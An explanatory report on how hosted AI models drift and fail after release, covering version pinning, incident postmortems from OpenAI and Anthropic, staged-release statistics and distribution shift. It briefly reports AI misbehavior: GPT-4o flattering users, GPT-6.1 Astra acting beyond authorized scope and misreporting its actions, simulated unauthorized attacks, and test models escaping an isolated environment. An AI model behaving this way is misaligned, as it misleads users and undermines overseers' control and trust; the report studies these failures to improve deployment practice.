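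Version pinning means that a customer chooses to stay on one fixed version of a model. Many providers offer versions with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and also general names that they can point at newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Pinning should protect a customer from that kind of surprise, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a dated version's configuration may change while the provider still regards it as the same model.

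| What the provider changes | Whether pinning a version protects the customer |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the provider retires that version |
| Standing instructions in the provider's own products | No, but customers who call the model from their own software write their own |
| Default settings | Only if the customer chooses the setting itself |
| Serving software | No |
| Routing | No |

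### Measuring the changes from outside

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early attempt to measure such changes by sending the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

| Task | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
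| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with the extra formatting removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions that need several searches | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

GPT-4's score on the prime number test fell because the model changed how it answered, not because it lost mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues had asked it to reason step by step. In March it did, in about 638 characters on average, but in June it usually gave only an answer, nearly always "composite". Half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50 percent. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

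The code result matters more for products built on the model. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. The same update would therefore have made a product that ran the output directly fail on most requests, while giving better code than before to one that stripped out the marks first. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so a steady average can hide new errors.

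Chauvin and colleagues note that the two versions Chen and colleagues compared were explicitly different. OpenAI offered both dated versions side by side, so a customer pinned to the March version would have seen no change for as long as OpenAI kept it available. That customer would also have missed the June version's improvements. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak (text that tricks a model into ignoring its rules) to 100 sensitive questions, the March version directly answered 78 percent of them and the June version 31 percent.

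Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by tracking the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some providers report on request. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each an address where a provider serves one model) and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers reported a change only when the shift was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

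Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, so the companies hosting them may have changed the serving software or used compressed copies. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, although at the average rate they would have shown about six. Microsoft's Azure service, which also hosts GPT-4o, showed one in that model. The researchers asked four providers to explain earlier changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

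Not all providers report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies and tests it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues as a reason for constant monitoring and uses one fixed set of questions for every model. These methods detect changes, but a customer still has to find out whether they matter. Most of what the public knows about changes that did matter comes from the providers' accounts.

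### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

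The problem arose in post-training, when the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the influence of its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

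Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Above one-third, training rewards flattery on every prompt of this kind, even if neither signal is faulty. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that changes to ChatGPT's memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and users in a small trial had liked the combined version.

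OpenAI describes this as an update to ChatGPT, so businesses whose own software called a dated version of GPT-4o probably kept that version.

### Claude, August to September 2025

The 2025 faults in Anthropic's Claude models were all in the software that serves them. On August 5, Anthropic began sending some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer documents. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the error far more common, and it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

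The harm fell unevenly, partly because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, if the software had routed each message separately, about 21 percent of 30-message conversations would have included at least one misrouted message. If it had kept each conversation on one server, 0.8 percent of conversations would have been affected, but every message in them would have been misrouted. Actual routing fell between these two cases. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

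Customers who bought Claude through other companies' cloud services were mostly unaffected by the misrouting. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18 percent, about one-ninetieth of the share in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service. On Google's Vertex AI, it was below 1 in 250,000.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

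The third fault is an example of what nuclear engineers call a latent fault. The software that finds the most probable next words on Google's chips sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending partly on how many requests the chips were handling together. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem also hid this error until August 26, when engineers rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the original cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time. The error affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

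Some users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by then developers were sharing examples widely on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting the model. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping the company find the bugs.

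Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether that flexibility is worth slower development and a worse experience for customers. Using several kinds of chip limited the damage, since the second and third faults couldn't affect requests that other chips handled. But it also meant that customers saw different symptoms at different rates, so their reports didn't point to a single cause.

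### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Claude Code had more problems the next spring, this time caused by changes to the product itself. These problems did not affect companies that called the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes. In one, on March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. It told users and let them choose a higher level, but most stayed on medium even after it added reminders. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

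On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it had done things. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the company released a fix on April 10. For 12 days, users with long sessions could have had both problems at once.

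The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Complaints then led Anthropic to run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic's real motive for deleting the old reasoning was to save money. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent with users. Anthropic's account is unusually detailed, but outsiders cannot check it independently.

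### How quickly people noticed

| Change | Who could have been affected | Days until the provider reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | ChatGPT's users generally | About 5 |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16 percent | 30 |
| Stray characters from Claude | Some requests to three models on Google's chips | 8 |
| Wrong word choices by Claude | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 and probably two other models | 9 to 17 |
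| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Users who kept the default | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 |
| Shorter answers in Claude Code | Users generally | 4 |

The two changes that reached nearly all of a product's users at once were also the shortest-lived. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the longest-lasting one was a deliberate choice that Anthropic had to be persuaded to reverse. But problems that affect more requests should be easier to notice. If 1 request in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, and a misrouted request is ten times as likely to cause one, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests raises complaints by about 7 percent, which is easy to mistake for chance. Misrouting 16 percent raises them to almost two and a half times the usual number.

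A fault that affects every user is hard to miss, which partly supports the optimists. But Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 weakens their argument that a shared model gives useful early warning. The first misrouted requests were the kind of small failure Wildavsky expected people to learn from. Anthropic received all the evidence, but it didn't recognize the problem for about three weeks, and in the meantime it made a change that increased the error rate twentyfold.

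All seven cases were also relatively easy to notice. Users could see the flattery, Thai characters and forgetfulness for themselves, and programmers are quick to complain in public. If a model began leaving allergies out of medical notes, it might take much longer for anyone to complain, and nobody knows how many such changes have gone unnoticed.

Businesses that use a model through an API may learn very little about a fault while it is happening. OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page on October 27, listing three affected parts of the API and saying that it was investigating. "Degraded performance" can mean slower replies as well as worse ones.

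*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers test an update to a hosted model on their own work before adopting it, as they would an update to any other software they depend on. This is sensible for changes that customers can postpone, which are mostly new versions of the weights. They can't postpone a change to the serving software or the routing, so their tests can only detect it after it has reached them.

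## What staged release catches and what it misses

Customers can't postpone a change to the serving software, but the provider can give it to a few of them first. Engineers call this staged release, or canary release. If the change goes to 1 percent of users and proves faulty, the provider can withdraw it before it reaches the other 99 percent. The failure then stays small and local, the kind Wildavsky wanted people to learn from.

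### The steps

A provider first runs offline tests, asking the new version fixed sets of questions before anyone uses it. OpenAI tests its models this way on mathematics, programming, conversation and safety. Its staff also talk to each new model and informally call these conversations "vibe checks".

OpenAI has since added a step between offline tests and live users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company replays past conversations and has the new model write the next reply. Reviewers then look for new faults and estimate how often known ones will occur. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for kinds of bad behavior whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method can't show how people would react to the new replies, since the users in those conversations were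 talking to an older model.

Next, the company's own staff use the model for real work. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of a model built to work alone for long periods exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring access.

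Providers usually first release a new version to outside users in an A/B test, giving it to a small random share of users while a control group keeps the old version. The provider then compares the two groups' ratings, complaints and habits. Unrelated events that change the number of complaints, such as exam season, affect both groups equally.

If nothing looks wrong, the provider widens the release in steps, perhaps to 5, 25 and then 100 percent of users, and waits for data at each step. It should decide in advance what result would make it roll back the update, because people easily explain away a bad number when a launch is close.

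### How large a trial has to be

If a flaw shows in a fraction *q* of interactions, the chance that *n* trial interactions reveal nothing is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

The 1-in-100,000 fault discussed earlier has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in the first 100,000 interactions and a 5 percent chance of never appearing in the first 300,000. As a rule of thumb, a provider needs about 3/*q* interactions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a flaw at least once, where *q* is the chance that the flaw appears in any one interaction.

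Large providers can collect 300,000 interactions quickly. A service with 100 million interactions a day that gives a new version to 1 percent of them reaches that number in about seven hours, with about three bad outcomes. Releasing the version to everyone would cause 1,000 a day. A hospital group with 1,000 consultations a day would need 300 days to run the same trial on its own.

But a flaw can appear without anyone reporting it. In the clinic example, staff reported 1 in 25 of the missing allergies. At that rate, the provider would need 7.5 million consultations, rather than 300,000, for a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report.

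Many faults also just make an ordinary complaint more common, so the provider has to compare the two groups' rates. Let *a* be the control group's complaint rate and *b* the trial group's. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

requests. The table assumes that 1 request in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint.

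| Rise in complaints that the update causes | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 24,000 |
| 50 percent | 78,000 |
| 10 percent | 1.6 million |
| 7 percent | 3.3 million |

Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to tell it from chance. On the previous section's assumptions, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would cause a rise about the size of the one in the last row, so even a careful trial could easily have missed the start of Anthropic's routing fault.

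Watching more measures produces more false alarms. A provider that tracks 100 measures at the 5 percent significance level will get about five false alarms from a harmless update. If it sets a stricter level to avoid them, it needs a larger trial to detect the same effects.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company updates it with new versions of the program and with small files of detection rules, which let it respond quickly to new kinds of attack. One of these rule files disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines on July 19, 2024.

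CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields. The program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The missing value didn't matter unless a rule had a specific entry in the 21st field, and in every test and in the first rules sent to customers, that field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. On July 19 the company sent out a rule with a specific entry there. The program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. The software that checked rule files before release hadn't caught the error because it was written as if the program supplied 21 values.

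The file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike had released it on the basis of tests from March. This kind of fault is the easiest to detect in a staged release, because any machine that loaded the file would crash the next time the program applied the rule. With *q* close to 1, a trial on a hundred machines would have been enough. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines first, the file would have disabled about 85,000 machines.

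However, staging the earlier files would not have revealed the fault. Several had already gone out safely because none of them used the 21st field. Only a trial of the update that triggered the fault could have caught it.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be fixed by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of the usual number to be back online. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small group of machines and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and can roll it back at any point. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files.

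AI providers make many changes that seem as routine as updating a rules file, and one of these made Anthropic's routing fault much worse. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, so it didn't announce the update in advance. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Flaws that a larger trial would not find

The same GPT-4o update passed a trial before its full release. The few users who tried it liked it, and the offline tests generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. It used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, and they didn't block a launch. Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users'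 approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

More trial users would have made this worse. If 55 percent of people prefer a flattering reply, the result is 10 standard errors above an even split after 10,000 comparisons, and 100 above after a million. The provider becomes more certain that users prefer the new version, which is true, but learns nothing about whether it is good for them.

A larger trial also can't reveal a flaw that nothing in the trial triggers. A tax assistant that passes a trial in June may fail in April, when people ask it different questions. Providers can protect hospitals by trying a change on low-stakes products first, but then the trial will include few of the situations hospitals face. No trial, however large or well chosen, covers events such as a pandemic.

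Some harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. Suppose an update makes AI-written clinical notes so fluent that doctors gradually stop checking them. Complaints would fall during a two-week trial, but the errors doctors missed would reach patients months later. A longer trial would help, but providers replace their models often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a harm that took six months to appear would probably show up after the version that caused it had been replaced.

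Other harm depends on how many users have the update. Suppose a new version of a hiring model wrongly rejects people who have taken time off to care for a relative. If 1 employer in 100 has it, those applicants find work elsewhere, and the employer's overall rejection rate may not change. If every employer has it, the same applicants can't get a job anywhere. Pandey and Singh's 100 agents, which all retried at once, are a simpler case, since one agent retrying alone would have done no harm.

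Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, makes a similar point about AI agents in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Baronchelli says that testing agents one at a time doesn't always predict how they behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. When a flaw depends on group size, the most dangerous step of a release can be the last one, from half the users to all of them, when most providers have stopped worrying.

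### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and whether it reported its actions accurately. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

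The model had also become less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with difficult tasks. Users might well have preferred the more persistent model in an A/B test, as they had preferred the flattering one, especially if they didn't know which of its reports were false.

Here, offline tests caught a flaw that could have improved the model's results in a trial with users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and similar behavior as reasons to block a launch, and it did so less than a year and a half later. This is only one case, and the evidence comes from OpenAI. Baronchelli notes that the company hasn't released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

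Comparing a model with its predecessor also has limits, because the predecessor may be unsafe too. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute had just published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it withheld. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned through the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. OpenAI would need to show that the improvement holds outside those tests.

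### Promises and legal duties

In November 2026 OpenAI published stricter rules for its most capable models, after a July incident in which models under test got out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before going from research to staff use and another before release to outside users. Before release, the company also examines the alerts its monitors raised during staff use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

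日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI's tests before staff use a model include replaying records of work by Codex, its programming tool. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

These reviews mainly address misuse and models that exceed their instructions. They also treat all outside users as one stage, so a model that passes the last review could in principle go from thousands of employees to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's A/B tests partly fill that gap. In 2025 the company also said it would sometimes add a volunteer trial before launch and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

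Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has criticized the thinking behind the company's "iterative deployment" approach. In Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI's account of its safety philosophy favors release unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. This matters in staged rollouts, where finding no problem counts as permission to expand the release. If the trial couldn't have contained the trigger for a failure, finding no problem is very weak evidence of safety.

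California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, like the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply, and says that its risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and on investigations of such incidents. Neither law requires developers to release a model in stages, although the EU's code of practice lists gradual access as one possible safeguard. The reporting duties cover grave events such as deaths, so a month of worse code or missing reasoning would probably not qualify. Regulators may therefore never hear of the small failures that would be most useful as warnings.

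Jackson thinks governments should decide whether models are safe enough to release, because companies have strong reasons to launch. Barez wants independent oversight of these decisions, which now depend on each company's voluntary process. Either arrangement would make a bad result harder to ignore, but a regulator that relies on the same tests would miss the same flaws.

### What waiting costs

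Stronger evidence takes time and money. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20 percent. Users also wait for improvements, though in the GPT-6.1 Astra case the wait was short because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November.

Competition raises the commercial cost of delaying a release. Jackson notes that OpenAI cancelled the model the day before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also expects companies trailing the leaders to be the most tempted to ignore safety concerns. A provider that stages its releases carefully bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who would never know about the failure it prevented.

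Urgent security fixes are the hardest case, because everyone outside the first group stays exposed during the trial. Suppose 10 million computers need a fix, and attackers break into 1 in 1,000 unprotected computers each day. Giving the fix to 1 percent and waiting a day leads to about 9,900 break-ins among the rest. If the fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling every computer that receives it, the staged release saves an average of 9,900 computers from being disabled. If a break-in and a disabled computer are equally bad, the harm from waiting equals the benefit.

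If the provider waits only an hour, the number of break-ins caused by the delay falls to about 410. The trial would still catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost at once, so a short trial for urgent fixes is nearly always worth the wait. It offers much less protection when a hurried change to an AI model, perhaps to block a new jailbreak, makes the model slightly worse at something else, because users seldom notice and complain within an hour.

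## World events that make every deployed model wrong at once

Changes in the world can make a model wrong without anyone altering it. A provider can't control when these happen, though it can decide when its own changes reach customers.

### Learning from the same past

A model learns from records of the past, so it works well only while new cases resemble the old ones. Researchers use the terms distribution shift and dataset shift for a mismatch between the two. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes a medical example, in which a test is trained on one group of patients and then used on a different one.

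World events can change the mix of cases a model sees, as when a hospital cancels routine surgery and only the sicker patients remain. They can also change what the same facts imply. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained to predict Covid deaths before there were vaccines would dangerously overestimate them afterward. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied patients at five Massachusetts hospitals who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because of Covid. About 33 percent died in the first months of the pandemic, compared with 15 percent by late 2022. A model that had learned the early death rate perfectly would have predicted more than twice the actual rate by then.

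A world event can make models fail together even if they have no code or developer in common. Suppose ten banks each build their own model of loan defaults from years in which 2 percent of borrowers defaulted, and their estimates range from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. If a recession raises the true rate to 5 percent, all ten estimates are 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points too low. Averaging them still leaves an error of about 3 points.

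### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented case. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts nurses to patients who may be developing sepsis and is made by the company that supplies the hospitals' patient-records software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at hospitals in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, allowing at most one per patient per day, and aligned the records by the date of the first Covid case.

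| Week | Patients in the hospitals each day | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first Covid case | 10,159 | 953 | 9 percent |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 percent |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 percent |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 percent |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 percent |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 percent |

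Part of the rise came from the hospitals having fewer patients. If all the patients who stayed away had been ones who wouldn't have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14 percent of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise, to 21 percent, came from a 43 percent increase in daily alerts.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, and many may have been. Shappell and colleagues found Covid-related sepsis in 28 percent of hospital stays in which the patient tested positive for the virus. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, which is treated mainly with antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a correct alert could still trigger the wrong response.

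Nurses noticed the problem because the alerts interrupted them too often. After they complained, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient.

Someone watching all 24 hospitals could have noticed about a week sooner. A week after the first case, the share of patients flagged had risen by about 1.2 percentage points. Counting each patient once, that rise was four standard errors for the whole group but less than one for a single hospital with 400 patients, which would have needed another week to be sure. Optimists cite this advantage when they argue for pooling evidence.

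### What more false alarms do to an alert

Suppose 10,000 patients include 100 with a dangerous condition, and an alert catches 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other patients. Then a new disease with similar symptoms arrives, and the false alarm rate rises to 15 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Patients wrongly flagged | 495 | 1,485 |
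| Share of all patients flagged | 5.8 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14 percent | 5 percent |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a model whose alerts were right 14.5 percent of the time, or about six false alerts for every true one.

The alert catches as many sick patients as before, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem, though the nurses would notice it. If they have time to check 575 patients and can't tell which alerts matter, they now get to 37 percent of the flagged patients and find about 29 of the 80 who are ill. If every hospital uses a similar model, they all have this problem in the same week, and none has staff to lend.

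### Credit, fraud and demand

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. About 35 percent reported worse performance, according to Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. That is about nine of the 26 banks surveyed, but the 26 together held around 88 percent of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The banks reported only whether the effect was small or large, not how much money was at stake or how long they took to recalibrate.

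Bholat and colleagues attribute the models' problems to rising unemployment and to lenders letting people postpone mortgage payments. In the United States, unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020, which in any earlier recession would have led to many defaults. But the government sent households money and lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and the share of borrowers behind on their loans fell. A credit model that had correctly learned the earlier link between unemployment and default would have turned away people who went on to repay.

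Fraud models commonly treat a sudden change in a customer's habits as a warning sign. In March 2020, millions of customers changed their habits within the same few weeks, as people who had always paid in shops began ordering online. Demand forecasts based on past sales also failed to predict the rush to buy toilet paper. A retailer that retrained its model on those weeks would then have ordered too much for the following months, when customers had already stocked up.

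### What language models don't know

A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and finding where their answers suddenly got worse. The last sharp drop came in October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, June 2024 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models therefore lacked information about somewhat different events. But an unforeseen event that happens after they are all deployed is missing from all of their training text.

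A model that lacks information about recent events does little harm if it declines to answer questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 percent of the questions about events after its last drop. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent and got most of the rest wrong.

Outdated answers are more worrying when the user, unlike someone asking about last week's news, may not know that the question involves something recent. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama model whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed help. The model relied on older American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt. It did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, cites a similar finding from medicine. Eight models did much worse on questions where new evidence had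 changed the accepted answer, and often gave the old one, because most of the literature they had learned from was old.

Better models may not solve this. *Asking For An Old Friend* also cites research in which newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on events after their release.

### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked the free default versions of several chatbots about the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and explained how people might have become confused. The search service Perplexity also denied it and suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Claude and Google's Gemini got it right, as the AI critic Gary Marcus noted the same day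 in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

Wired attributed the errors to training cutoffs (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT). CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees, more convincingly. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Searching costs money and takes time, so automatic routing selects which questions trigger a search, and it probably failed here. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used a weaker model or less effort to answer it. CJR calls this a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date answers.

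None of the four products had learned about the raid in training, but only the two that didn't look up the news failed.

### How far live search repairs this

Models make far fewer errors about recent events when the software searches for current information. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote 200 questions about events in November and December 2025 that needed information from several articles. They gave each model the same search tool and allowed up to five searches and five page visits.

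| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10 percent | 84.5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 percent | 82 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 percent | 74 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 percent | 60.5 percent |

The search software matters as much as the model. GPT-5.2 reached 90 percent with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40 percent with Anthropic's.

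Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. The best got more than 95 percent right. In a one-day check, scores were 16 to 17 points lower when the questions had no answer options, which is closer to how people really ask. Turning search off for the North American questions lowered scores by 31 to 46 points.

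Products that depend on search can all go wrong because of what the search returns. Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 72 percent came from finding nothing useful or finding a different source from the one the question was about. For example, a BBC report in Hindi said that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10 to 12 percent. Products from all four providers tested made similar wrong substitutions, even though the providers cited noticeably different websites. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The researchers sent all their questions from the United States, which may have exaggerated the bias toward English sources.

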